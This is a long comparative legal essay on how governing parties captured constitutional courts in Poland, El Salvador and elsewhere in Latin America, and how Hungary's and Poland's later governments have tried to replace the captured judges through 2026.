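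Law and Justice members said that the law clarified procedure and strengthened civil rights, and one complained that the judges came to work only twice a week. But none of these rules would have made the Tribunal decide faster. According to a Council of Europe press release, the Venice Commission concluded that together they would have made the Tribunal ineffective.

On 9 March 2016 twelve judges declared the whole law unconstitutional, disregarding its quorum of thirteen. They reasoned that a rule could not be both the basis of their judgment and its subject, and that a full bench meant all the judges who were able to sit. The government answered that the judgment broke the law in force. This objection is serious, because procedural rules cannot constrain a court that may disregard them whenever it dislikes them. But if the Tribunal had obeyed the rule, parliament could have protected any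 law from review by setting a quorum the Tribunal could not meet. The judges set aside only the procedural rules that the applicants had challenged, and the Venice Commission accepted that they could.

The government then refused to publish the judgment. A ruling of the Tribunal takes effect on publication in the official journal, which the prime minister's office controls. The office had already delayed publishing the ruling of 3 December 2015 for almost two weeks. This time it waited until June 2018, and published the judgment with a note saying that the Tribunal had broken the law in issuing it and that the statute concerned was no longer in force.

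A third law, of July 2016, was milder in some respects, but it required the Tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge whom Duda had sworn in. The Council of Europe press release *Venice Commission* (2016) reported the experts' view that the law gave parliament and the executive excessive power over the judiciary. The Tribunal struck down this requirement in August, and the government refused to publish that judgment too. Neither side could now make the other give way, because the government could ignore the rulings but the stand-ins could not sit while Rzepliński assigned the cases.

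### The change of president

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. By then Law and Justice had filled two more seats through ordinary vacancies. It had still chosen only a minority of the judges, seven of fifteen counting the stand-ins and four of twelve without them.

Shortly before Andrzej Rzepliński left office as president of the Tribunal, parliament created the post of acting president and had Duda fill it. The law required the acting president to assign cases to all judges who had taken the oath before Duda, and let those judges help nominate candidates for the permanent post. On 20 December 2016 Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska acting president. The same day, she admitted the three judges who had been elected to seats already filled, and called the judges together to vote on candidates.

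According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Rule of law* (2025), a press release on its later judgment against Poland, eight of the fourteen judges at the meeting refused to vote because they wanted to wait for the fifteenth, who was absent. So no more than six voted, although the constitution required candidates to have the support of a majority of the judges. The stand-ins took part, and without them the eight would have outnumbered the other judges present by eight to three. Duda nevertheless received the candidates' names and made Przyłębska the permanent president.

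As the Tribunal's president, Julia Przyłębska now decided which judges heard each case. In October 2017 a five-judge panel considered a challenge to the provisions that had admitted the stand-ins, the judges elected to seats that had already been filled. Two of the stand-ins, Muszyński and Cioch, sat on the panel, and Muszyński presided. The panel upheld the provisions by four votes to one. It held that the earlier rulings had never decided any individual judge's status and that judges could not assume office without taking the oath.

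The government maintained that the law set neutral criteria for forming panels, such as alphabetical order and the number of pending cases. But even neutral selection would have put stand-ins on most panels. If three of fifteen judges are stand-ins and five are drawn at random, only 792 of the 3,003 possible panels, about 26 per cent, contain none. The Commissioner for Human Rights, an ombudsman who can bring cases before the Tribunal, asked in sixteen cases for stand-ins to be removed from panels. Some stand-ins helped decide requests for their own removal. The Commissioner eventually withdrew several challenges to important laws, so the government avoided review of those laws.

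Law and Justice then completed its capture of the Tribunal by filling ordinary vacancies. It gained its eighth seat in February 2017. Without the three stand-ins, it would not have reached eight until December 2019. Eleven judges decided the Constitutional Tribunal's *The Act of 13 January 2023 amending the Supreme Court Act* (2023), two days before the party left government. The Sejm had elected all eleven since December 2015, and two held stand-in seats.

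### The abortion ruling of 2020

Polish law had allowed abortion in three situations since 1993. One was a severe and irreversible impairment of the foetus or an incurable disease threatening its life. On 22 October 2020 the Tribunal ruled this exception unconstitutional, and mass protests followed.

The constitution requires the state to protect the life of every human being but does not say whether this includes the unborn. In 1997, before its capture, the Tribunal annulled a law that allowed abortion for women in hardship. The 2020 ruling extended that interpretation, so it is better described as reinterpreting a commitment than as overriding one. Only two of the thirteen judges dissented, so the result did not depend on the stand-ins' votes. Law and Justice would probably have won this case even if it had accepted the three October judges, because by 2020 it had filled most of the other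 seats through ordinary vacancies.

Parliament could have repealed the exception by an ordinary vote, but in 2016 the Sejm had backed away from a near-total ban after large demonstrations. Going through the Tribunal let the party avoid a parliamentary vote. It also entrenched the result, since a later majority could not restore the exception by ordinary law unless the Tribunal reversed its ruling. A party that lacks the votes to amend a constitution can therefore use a court it controls to add constitutional commitments as well as remove them.

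### The rulings of 2021 on EU law

By 2021 the EU's Court of Justice had repeatedly found that Law and Justice's changes to the ordinary courts threatened their independence. It had ordered Poland to suspend a new chamber's power to discipline judges and held that national courts could examine whether a judge's appointment was lawful.

The Tribunal rejected both positions. In July 2021 it held that the EU Court had exceeded its powers by issuing such orders about the organisation of Polish courts. In October, at Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's request, it ruled that parts of the EU's founding treaty, as the EU Court read them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around*, an analysis of the later EU judgment, explains that this ruling barred Polish judges from using EU law to examine how other judges had been appointed.

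A respectable argument for these rulings is that if a state has given the EU only limited powers, its own courts may have reason to ask where those limits lie. Poland's constitution is, by its own terms, the country's supreme law, and the Tribunal had insisted on that supremacy in 2005, soon after Poland joined the EU. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the EU Court had exceeded its powers in one of its judgments.

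When Poland joined the EU, it promised to keep its courts independent, and it could change that treaty commitment only with the other members' agreement or by leaving. The Polish constitution also guarantees independent courts. The Tribunal's rulings freed the government from outside enforcement of a duty it was accused of breaking, and left Polish judges without one of their main means of enforcing it themselves. The Tribunal presented the rulings as interpretation, but in substance they overrode the treaty commitment.

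The October 2017 decision on the stand-ins is an even clearer case of overriding an entrenched commitment. The constitution makes the Tribunal's judgments final and binding on everyone, but the panel reached the opposite result from the August 2016 ruling while maintaining that the earlier judgments had decided something else.

### When a court does not count as a court

In *Xero Flor*, a Polish turf-growing company sought compensation for damage that wild boar and deer had done to its crop. A ministerial regulation reduced the amount, and the company complained to the Tribunal that only a statute could limit its property rights. In July 2017 a five-judge panel, with Muszyński preparing the case, ended the proceedings by three votes to two without deciding the complaint. The company then argued before the European Court of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's court in Strasbourg, that a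 panel including Muszyński was not a "tribunal established by law", which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees to anyone whose civil rights are in dispute.

The Strasbourg court had set out a test for such claims in December 2020, in a case about Icelandic judges. It has three steps:

1. There must, in principle, be a manifest breach of the country's own law on appointing judges, meaning one that an observer can objectively identify.
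2. The breach must affect a fundamental rule of appointment, one that protects judges from undue interference. Technical slips do not count.
3. The court considers whether national courts reviewed the breach and dealt with its consequences in line with the Convention.

At the first step of its test, the European Court of Human Rights found three breaches. The new Sejm had declared the October elections of judges void, which it had no power to do. It had elected judges to seats that were already filled. President Duda had refused to swear in the rightful judges but had sworn in most of their rivals within hours.

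The government replied that the Tribunal had ruled only on statutes, never on whether a particular person was a judge, and that nobody in Poland could challenge an election by the Sejm. The Strasbourg judges pointed out that the second argument did not explain how the new Sejm and Duda could challenge the October elections. They gave little or no weight to the 2017 decision in the stand-ins' favour, because two of the judges who made it were ruling on their own status. The government's second argument also weakened its case at the third step, because if nobody could challenge the election, no Polish court could have repaired the breach.

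On 7 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation, which it announced in *Election to Constitutional Court irregular, rendering bench unlawful* (2021). Notes from Poland's *Poland's constitutional court not a tribunal established by law, rules ECHR* (2021) reported that the Tribunal's head denied that the ruling had any legal basis.

The judgment relied heavily on the Tribunal's rulings from before its capture. If Law and Justice had gained control before 3 December 2015, there would have been no authoritative Polish ruling that three seats were already filled. The test leaves some room for such cases, because a procedure that appears to follow national law can still defeat the purpose of the guarantee. Justice Schreiner took a similar view of South Africa's enlarged Senate in *Collins*, but the majority rejected it. However, filling every vacancy with loyal judges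 by the correct procedure would probably pass the test, and Law and Justice obtained most of its seats that way.

### The EU judgment of December 2025

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, sued Poland in 2023 over the two rulings of 2021 and the Tribunal's composition. On 18 December 2025, in Case C-448/23, the EU Court upheld every part of the claim. It held that the Tribunal had denied people effective judicial protection and disregarded the primacy of EU law. It also held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because the appointments of three judges in 2015 and its president in 2016 were irregular.

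*Xero Flor* concerned a panel that included a stand-in, whereas the EU Court's conclusion covered the whole Tribunal. In *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski argues that the irregular appointments and the absence of the three rightful judges had together contaminated the entire institution. This helps explain the emphasis on the president, who can influence which judges sit on every case, while an irregular judge directly affects only the cases that judge hears.

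The EU Court also rejected an approach that Hungary's Constitutional Court had taken in 2016. According to Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, the EU Court held that national courts cannot override EU law by invoking constitutional identity or by declaring that the EU has exceeded its powers. National judges who doubt that the EU acted within its powers must refer the question to the EU Court.

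Critics can object that the EU Court was judging its own dispute, because the Tribunal had denied the EU Court's authority before the EU Court found that the Tribunal was not a proper court. A former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" meant to deprive Poland of its sovereignty, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). The EU Court answered that Poland had freely joined a system whose treaties gave the Court the last word on EU law, which is a good answer on the meaning of the treaties. The finding about appointments also has independent support, because the Tribunal itself had held in 2015, before its conflict with the EU Court began, that the three seats were taken.

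The judgment did not settle what happens to the Tribunal's past decisions, as Diritti Comparati observes. If every ruling by an irregular bench were void, the 1993 abortion exception would presumably return, but people who had relied on less controversial rulings would lose their protection.

### Law and Justice's case

Law and Justice's strongest argument is that Civic Platform tried to pack the Tribunal first. The Sejm had elected the five departing judges in 2006, when Law and Justice led the government. If Civic Platform had chosen all five successors, parliaments it dominated would have elected almost every judge on the Tribunal. Civic Platform changed the law when Law and Justice was gaining support, and elected the judges less than three weeks before it lost the election. The Tribunal agreed that Civic Platform had no right to fill two of the seats. Agence Europe's *Reforms of Constitutional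 Court impinge upon rule of law, says Venice Commission* (2016) reported that the Commission spoke of a "joint responsibility" and did not blame the Law and Justice majority alone.

Law and Justice also accused the judges of helping to write the law they were defending. Rzepliński and his deputy had taken part in the parliamentary work on the bill. But Kropiwnicki proposed the clause about the five seats at a late committee session, and in December 2015 the Tribunal struck down the part of it that favoured Civic Platform.

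These arguments justify cancelling two of the October elections, as the Tribunal did, but not the other three. Law and Justice could argue that an outgoing parliament should leave vacancies to its successor. Republicans made a similar argument for blocking Obama's nominee in 2016. Both arguments are weak because the convention they appeal to was not an agreed rule. The Tribunal held that the sitting Sejm had a duty to fill a vacancy if it could.

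Law and Justice also gave up a legal remedy. Its members had challenged the clause on 23 October, and the Tribunal planned to hear that part of the case on 25 November. They withdrew the challenge on 10 November, after winning the election. Civic Platform members then filed the same complaint against their own party's law, which led to the ruling of 3 December. The new Sejm declared all five elections void on 25 November, the day originally set for the hearing. If Law and Justice had only wanted to undo its rival's overreach, it could have waited for the ruling, so its conduct suggests that it wanted all five seats.

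Law and Justice's argument about the oath would give Poland's president a veto over judges whom the Sejm elects under the constitution. The party has held this view since losing power, and the argument resurfaced in 2026 in a dispute over the oaths of judges elected by the new majority.

Defenders of the Tribunal also object to condemning fifteen judges because of three. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, a defence of the December elections by the Center for Fundamental Rights, a conservative institute in Budapest, describes the dispute as a pretext for the government that took office in 2023 to ignore binding judgments. XYZ's *Constitutional Tribunal at a crossroads* reports that this government stopped publishing rulings in which stand-ins had taken part. Unlike Law and Justice in 2016, it can cite two European courts in its support, but both governments decided which of the Tribunal's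 judgments would take effect.

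## El Salvador, 2021: replacing a whole bench and lifting a re-election ban

At its first sitting, on 1 May 2021, El Salvador's newly elected Legislative Assembly replaced all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the division of the Supreme Court that has the last word on what the constitution means. In Poland, Law and Justice had needed more than a year to gain control of the Constitutional Tribunal. Four months after their appointment, the new Salvadoran judges ruled that President Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although the Chamber had previously read the constitution as forbidding it.

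### A ban that no majority could amend

El Salvador's constitutions have barred immediate re-election since 1841. The 1983 constitution did so through several articles:

- Article 152 lists people who may not be candidates for president. They include anyone who was president for more than six months of "the immediately preceding period", or who held the office in the six months before the new term starts.
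- Article 154 sets a five-year term and says that the president may not continue for one day more.
- Article 88 calls alternation in the presidency indispensable and obliges citizens to rise up if someone violates it.
- Article 131 requires the Assembly to disown a president who stays on after the term ends.
- Article 75 takes away the political rights of anyone who promotes the president's re-election.

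A majority of one Assembly and two thirds of the next could amend most of the constitution. But Article 248 ruled out any amendment to the articles on alternation in the presidency, so even a two-thirds majority like the one that let Fidesz rewrite Hungary's constitution could not have changed them. LatinNews, a news service on the region, judged that no other Latin American constitution barred re-election so emphatically.

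In June 2014 the Chamber held that the electoral authority should not have registered Antonio Saca, president from 2004 to 2009, as a candidate in that February's election, which he lost. A few weeks later, in *158-2013 Inconstitucionalidad* (2014), the judges restated the rule as requiring two full terms to pass before a former president could return. Under that rule, Bukele, who took office in June 2019, would have to leave in 2024 and wait until 2034 to return.

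### Five judges in one evening

Bukele had been quarrelling with the Chamber since 2020, when it ruled that he could not confine people to their homes during the COVID-19 pandemic without a law from the Assembly. He said he would disobey one ruling, and he accused the judges of ordering him, in another, to kill tens of thousands of Salvadorans. In February 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats, counting ten won jointly with an allied party. That was exactly the two-thirds majority that Article 186 requires to dismiss a Supreme Court judge.

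At its first sitting, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges and their substitutes, citing Article 186 as its authority. The vote was 64 to 19, according to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato. Bukele defended the vote by pointing out that the constitution allowed dismissal for specific causes established in advance by law. But the decree dismissed the judges for their own decisions. It condemned "unpopular" judgments and the annulment of health ministry orders during the pandemic, according to a summary in OUDH's *El Salvador's Press Archive*, a university human rights observatory's collection. The judges had no hearing. The Conferencia Iberoamericana de Justicia Constitucional (2021), an association of constitutional courts, responded that a judge may be removed early only for causes already in the law, by a reasoned decision and with procedural guarantees.

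The judges tried to annul their own dismissal. At 8.22 that evening all five signed an order, *Mandamiento judicial de inconstitucionalidad 1-2021* (2021), which accepted that the Assembly could dismiss judges but held that it had abused this power. Their first main ground was that the vote violated judicial independence, because it followed no proper procedure and punished judges for displeasing the president. Their second was that it violated the republican form of government, because it would leave nobody to check the president or the Assembly. They predicted that the Assembly would choose replacements who would not exercise any real control.

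The order had an obvious weakness because the judges were ruling on their own jobs. Nobody had brought a case, and the law on constitutional proceedings did not provide for the type of order they issued. The judges replied that no other institution could stop the concentration of power in time, and that other constitutional courts had acted on their own initiative in such emergencies. They cited Guatemala in 1993, where President Jorge Serrano tried to dissolve Congress and replace the senior judges. Serrano lost power within a week, but only because the army and others withdrew their support. Nobody with comparable power backed the Salvadoran judges. The Assembly ignored their order and installed five replacements the same night, as Gavarrete, Lazo and colleagues (2021) reported in the newspaper *El Faro*.

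All five judges were replaced, although three replacements would have been enough if the old judges were united against the government and the court decided by simple majority. Waiting for vacancies would have been too slow, because Supreme Court judges serve nine-year terms and four of the five had been elected only in November 2018. Bukele could have expected at most one vacancy before the 2024 election.

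The new judges then ruled out a legal challenge to the dismissals, holding in two cases that courts could not review the Assembly's decisions to remove officials. *Justicia en pausa*, a study of the new Chamber's first hundred days by the Due Process of Law Foundation (DPLF) and partner organisations, notes that this reversed case law going back at least to 1993, under which no act of public power was exempt from review.

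The same study found that the new judges followed earlier case law in many routine matters, including treatment for haemophilia patients and voting rights for Salvadorans abroad. But the Chamber received fewer requests to strike down laws, with 162 in 2020 and 60 in the first nine months of 2021. These figures are hard to interpret because the old judges were still in office for the first four months of 2021, and the pandemic may have increased the 2020 total. Still, the 2021 rate was also well below the rates for 2018 and 2019, which is consistent with people no longer expecting to win.

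### The ruling of September 2021

Bukele was not a party to the case that produced the re-election ruling. In early 2021 a citizen, Salvador Anaya, asked the Chamber to strip Nancy Díaz de Martínez of her political rights under Article 75. She was a candidate for an allied party and had supported Bukele's re-election in a newspaper interview. In February the old judges agreed to hear the case. On 3 September, in *1-2021 Pérdida de derechos de ciudadanía* (2021), the new judges dismissed it, partly because press reports were not sufficient proof of what she had said. The dismissal would have settled the case, but they also reinterpreted the ban and ordered the electoral tribunal to let a sitting president run for a second term.

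The judges relied mainly on the word "candidate" in Article 152, which says who may not be a candidate for president, not who may not be president. They therefore counted "the immediately preceding period" back from the term in which the candidate is campaigning, not from the term he hopes to win. Bukele would campaign during the 2019 to 2024 term, so the preceding period was 2014 to 2019, when somebody else was president. The table shows how this reading affected people who wanted to be president from 2024 to 2029.

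| When the candidate was president | 2014 ruling | 2021 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 only | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2014–2019 only | Barred | Barred |
| 2019–2024 only | Barred | Allowed |
| 2014–2024 | Barred | Barred |

The 2021 judges accused their 2014 predecessors of overlooking the word "candidate". This is hard to believe, because the 2014 ruling against Saca depended on that word. Saca wanted the term that began in 2014, and someone else had been president in the term just before it. The 2014 judges could bar him only by counting back from the campaign, as the new judges did. The 2014 judges barred sitting presidents separately, under Articles 75, 131 and 154. The 2021 ruling kept the first bar and dropped the second, so a president who still controlled the government could run, but one who had been out of office for five years could not.

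That result makes little sense if the ban is meant to stop presidents from using their office to win elections. The judges answered that a president who has governed badly faces closer scrutiny than other candidates. That is true, but the argument doesn't apply to a president who is popular or uses public money to campaign. The judges also required a president seeking re-election to take leave for the last six months of the term, so that he could not exploit the office. This let them reconcile the ruling with the second part of Article 152, but in requiring it they conceded that incumbents have an advantage.

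The judges also had to narrow the other articles. They said that alternation, which Article 88 requires, meant regular elections, and that Articles 131 and 154 only stopped a president from staying in office without winning one. Articles 131 and 154 can be read that way, but Article 88 then becomes largely redundant, because the constitution already required elections. Article 75 is even harder to narrow, because it punishes support for "re-election or continuation" and so treats re-election as a separate offence. The judges said it must mean re-election beyond ten years in office. They added that the rules on alternation were aimed at presidents who had lost the people's approval. But such presidents would usually lose the election anyway, so this view makes the ban mostly unnecessary.

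Some of the ruling's arguments are better. The judges compared Article 152 with the 1962 constitution, which said that certain people could not "be President" in the next term, and argued that the 1983 drafters had changed the wording on purpose. The comparison has some merit, although the clause they quoted dealt with people who had stepped in for an elected president. Reading limits on political rights narrowly is also reasonable, especially when the penalty is losing those rights altogether. The judges also cited the American Convention on Human Rights, which lists the grounds on which states may restrict the right to stand for office and does not mention term limits. However, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, had advised in June 2021 that the Convention does not give presidents a right to indefinite re-election.

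The Chamber's earlier case law let it abandon a precedent if it rested on a mistaken interpretation, if the facts had changed, or if the court's membership had changed. The new judges relied on the alleged mistake and the change in membership. By this reasoning, a government that replaces the judges also creates a legal ground for reversing their decisions. But normal turnover had not changed the interpretation. None of the judges dismissed in May 2021 had taken part in the 2014 ruling, yet they relied on it in February when they agreed to hear Anaya's case.

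### From one re-election to any number

The electoral tribunal announced the next day that it would obey because the ruling could not be appealed, according to The Independent. Opponents tried again to block Bukele when he registered as a candidate in 2023. One argument was that the tribunal should follow the 2014 decision because it was a full judgment and the 2021 one was not (El Salvador Now's *Court ruling orders Bukele to wait two terms before running again* (2023)). The human rights organisation Cristosal called the newer interpretation a fraud on the constitution and asked the tribunal to reject him (El Salvador Now's *Cristosal* (2023)). The tribunal let him run. Bukele took leave in December, and in February 2024 he won about 85 per cent of the vote.

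The 2021 ruling had limited presidents to ten years in office. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly removed that limit by amending the constitution to allow indefinite re-election. El Salvador Now's *From term limits to no limits* (2025) gives the vote as 57 to 3 and the governing party's reasons as cheaper elections and greater stability. The Assembly could act this quickly because the amendment procedure had already changed. In April 2024 the outgoing deputies approved a reform that let a single Assembly amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote, and the next Assembly ratified it in January 2025. Article 248 barred amendments to the rule on alternation in the presidency, but it did not expressly bar amendments to its own requirement that two successive Assemblies approve a constitutional change. South Africa's drafters had avoided this gap in 1909 by extending section 152's protection to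 section 152 itself.

In August 2025 the opposition deputy Claudia Ortiz and a left-wing movement challenged the amendment before the Constitutional Chamber (El Salvador Now's *Citizens urge Supreme Court to declare indefinite reelection unconstitutional* (2025)). They could quote the 2021 ruling in which the judges themselves called re-election beyond two terms illegitimate and said that the Chamber could review amendments passed in breach of the amendment rules. But the judges also said in that ruling that tying the people to a text written decades earlier was an excessive restriction "disguised as legal certainty", an argument that applies equally to a ten-year limit on the presidency.

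### The argument from the electoral mandate

Bukele's supporters can say that voters approved each step. In 2021, after a year of public conflict between him and the judges, voters gave his party two thirds of the Assembly, the majority the constitution requires to dismiss judges. In 2024 they re-elected him, knowing that lawyers disputed his right to run. Article 248 also left them no ordinary way to lift the ban, however many of them wanted to. A rule that no majority can change is harder to defend than one that a very large majority can change, especially when most of the people living under it were too young to vote when it was adopted, or not yet born.

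The 2024 result is good evidence that most Salvadorans wanted Bukele to stay, but weaker evidence that they wanted to give up an independent court, which was not on the ballot. The ban also restricted voters less than the judges suggested. They cited the people's right to continue with a political programme, but Nuevas Ideas could have kept its programme and chosen another candidate. A term limit is meant to apply to popular presidents, who are the most likely to win again. If a large election victory is enough to set the limit aside, it gives no protection when a president has the support to concentrate power.

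### Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia

Courts in other Latin American countries had already lifted term limits for sitting presidents. In 2009, Nicaraguan judges loyal to Daniel Ortega's party held that the ban on consecutive re-election violated his right to equality. They met without the opposition's judges and filled their places with substitutes. In Honduras, Congress dismissed four of the five constitutional judges in a single night in December 2012. The new bench set aside the absolute ban on re-election in 2015. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress during the dismissals, won a second presidential term in 2017.

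Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal twice allowed Evo Morales to run for another term. In 2013 it let him seek a third term by ruling that his first did not count, because Bolivia had been refounded under a new constitution in 2009 (EnSegundos' *Evo Morales podrá ser candidato a presidente por tercera vez* (2013)). Voters narrowly rejected a fourth term in a 2016 referendum. His allies then asked the Tribunal to set aside the constitutional term limit, arguing that it conflicted with the American Convention, and the judges agreed in November 2017.

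Dixon and Landau point out that such rulings misuse a doctrine meant to protect democracy, under which courts in several countries have held constitutional amendments invalid because they would destroy the constitution's basic principles. In Honduras and Bolivia, judges used similar reasoning against limits on presidential power that were already in the constitution. El Salvador's judges, however, said they had no power to declare part of the constitution unconstitutional and claimed only to be correcting a misreading. The article *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador* argues that the ruling nevertheless changed the constitution and put the will of the people above the text, as courts had done in Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela.

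A ruling that lifts a term limit can be reversed. In December 2023, after its membership had changed, Bolivia's tribunal held that indefinite re-election was not a human right, which blocked Morales from returning. This ruling, too, suited the sitting president, Luis Arce, who had by then fallen out with Morales.

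## Replacing captured judges in Hungary and Poland after a change of government

When a party that has captured a constitutional court loses an election, its judges can remain in office. Donald Tusk's coalition inherited such a court from Law and Justice in Poland in December 2023, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party inherited one from Fidesz in Hungary in May 2026. Tusk has never had the votes to amend the Polish constitution, but Magyar has the two-thirds majority needed to amend Hungary's. By mid-September Tisza had ended the terms of five of Hungary's fifteen constitutional judges and elected six new ones. The Polish coalition has elected eight judges since March 2026, but only three of them have been able to take their seats.

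### The petition that lost its quorum

Magyar had called on Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court, and Tamás Sulyok, the president of the republic, to resign, but both stayed in office. On 11 June Sulyok asked the Court whether parliament could amend the constitution to deal with one person's situation instead of making a general rule. Polt called an extraordinary hearing, but seven of the fifteen judges withdrew from the case, according to Daily News Hungary, an English-language news site. The full court needs ten judges to decide anything and only eight remained, so Polt took the case off the agenda.

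The judges had reasons not to rule on Sulyok's question. It concerned an amendment that parliament had not yet passed, and the answer might affect their own jobs. But that last concern applied to all fifteen judges, and eight did not withdraw. A ruling for Sulyok would also have been hard to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment's ban on reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

Fidesz and its ally had nominated every judge, so the episode is some evidence that the Court would not always have obstructed the new government. This evidence is weak, because the seven may have been adjusting to a new majority that could remove them.

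### The Seventeenth Amendment

Parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 13 July. It ended Sulyok's term, and he left office on 19 July. In August parliament replaced him with András Baka, whom Fidesz had removed as head of the Supreme Court in 2011. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, describes four changes to the Constitutional Court:

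- Judges must leave at 70. Fidesz had abolished this limit in 2013. The restored limit applies to sitting judges.
- New judges serve nine years instead of twelve, and parliament still cannot re-elect them.
- The judges again choose their own president. Fidesz had given that choice to parliament.
- The Court can again review laws on public finances without the restrictions that Fidesz imposed in 2010.

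The last two changes make governing harder for any government, including Tisza's. Shorter terms also mean Tisza's judges will leave earlier than under Fidesz's rules. But Tisza kept the rule that had done most to let Fidesz capture the Court. As the newspaper Népszava noted in *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026), the procedure for selecting judges has not changed, so Tisza can nominate and elect them with its two-thirds majority, without anyone else's consent.

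Besides changing the Court, the amendment cut the number of subjects on which parliament needs a two-thirds vote to legislate, which will help future governments that have only an ordinary majority. It also limited members of parliament to twelve years in office, counting years already served. Gizińska calculates that this bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. The limit affects no members of Tisza, a new party, according to *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) in the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet.

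### Five departures and six arrivals

Accounts of the amendment differ on how many judges it removed. Gizińska counts four, as does Wahl in a chronology of Hungarian events for the legal journal eucrim. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) reports that Fidesz counted five in a memorandum to the Venice Commission.

Five judges lost their seats, four of them through the age limit. Polt, Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász and Zoltán Lomnici had passed the age of 70, and their terms ended on 1 September. The fifth, the former Fidesz member of parliament Csaba Hende, had already left in July. In an interview published as Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi said that the government had removed Hende because he had spent twelve years in parliament.

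Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to Hende's seat on 27 July. On 15 September it elected Nóra Chronowski, András György Kovács, Miklós Ligeti, Árpád Gábor Orosz and Zsolt Szomora, each by 137 votes to 6, as ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reported. The court had been full before five judges left, so one of the six new judges presumably had to wait for another vacancy. This was most likely the seat of the deputy president, Ágnes Czine, whose twelve-year term was due to end in mid-November according to Székelyhon's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság elnökét Magyarországon* (2026).

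The Hungarian Helsinki Committee points out that four judges on the old bench had won votes from both Fidesz and part of the opposition. All four were young enough to stay. If the sixth newcomer did take Czine's place, the bench changed as follows.

| | Elected by Fidesz alone | Elected by Fidesz with some opposition votes | Elected by Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Late September 2026 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
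| After Czine's term | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Tisza has therefore ended Fidesz's majority on the court but does not yet have its own. Even if all its own judges sided with it, it would need at least two from the other groups to win a case. By comparison, Fidesz took almost three years after its 2010 victory to elect eight judges by itself.

### The Court in November 2026

On 2 November the judges elected Sonnevend as their president for three years. The vote was eleven to one, with two abstentions, according to Infostart's *Patyi András is kapott voksot az Alkotmánybíróság elnökválasztásán* (2026). With Czine still in office, Tisza had put at most five of the judges on the Court, so at least six of Sonnevend's votes must have come from judges chosen by Fidesz.

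Nine days later Infostart reported, in *Fontos védőhálót veszíthet el az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026), that the government wanted to repeal the rule preventing the Court's budget from falling below the previous year's. The bill would not cut the judges' pay, which other legislation fixes, and it does not specify any savings. But a government that is restoring an independent court has little reason to remove one of the court's protections against parliament. The bill was due for a vote about three weeks later.

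The Venice Commission has yet to give its opinion on the amendment. Sulyok asked for one on 29 May. The Commission first treated his request as urgent, but moved it to the ordinary procedure on the day parliament passed the amendment. A delegation visited Budapest in October, and Magyar Nemzet expects the opinion in December, almost five months after Sulyok left office. The opinion will not bind Hungary (Infostart, *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság*, 2026), and it will come too late to influence the appointments.

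### Poland's eight judges and their oaths

Tusk's coalition could not shorten judges' terms, so it had to wait for seats to become vacant. It had enough votes in the Sejm to fill them but did not start until March 2026. By then some seats had been empty for more than a year, because the nine-year terms of judges elected in December 2015 had ended in late 2024.

On 13 March the Sejm elected six judges. President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, invited Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek to take the oath before him on 1 April, but not Krystian Markiewicz, Marcin Dziurda, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska or Maciej Taborowski. *The Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal about the Principles and Procedure* (Boy 2026) quotes the explanation that there were "serious flaws" in the procedure. But the Sejm had elected all six on the same day by the same procedure, so a flaw in it should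 have disqualified Bentkowska and Szostek too.

The other four took the oath in the Sejm on 9 April and sent President Nawrocki a notarised record of it. Bogdan Święczkowski, the Tribunal's president, refused to let them hear cases. On 5 May, at the four judges' request, the European Court of Human Rights issued interim measures, which are urgent orders that apply while a case is pending. Nawrocki dismissed the measures.

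The same happened with the next two judges. Nawrocki accepted Sławomir Patyra's oath on 28 July, according to Do Rzeczy's *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (2026), but did not invite Maciej Berek, who took his oath in the Sejm.

The legal argument is partly about the statute's requirement that a new judge take the oath *wobec* the president, which can mean "in the presence of" or "towards" him. Nawrocki insists on the first meaning. The eight judges argued for the second in a joint statement in October, published in Interia's *Nawrocki nie przyjmuje ślubowania, sędziowie wydali oświadczenie*. They said that they had addressed the oath to the president, that taking it in his palace was only a custom, and that the statute gave him no power to refuse.

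Nawrocki's reading of the word is the more natural one for a ceremony. But even if he must be present when judges take the oath, it does not follow that he may decide which of them can take it. The constitution has the Sejm choose the judges and does not mention the oath.

### Ruling K 3/26

On 12 May the Tribunal ruled in Nawrocki's favour in case K 3/26, which Law and Justice deputies had brought in February, before the Sejm elected the new judges. It held that the president's duty to receive new judges' oaths was not absolute. As guardian of the constitution, he could take time to examine a judge's election, and he might have to refuse the oath in "an extraordinary, objective and unambiguous situation".

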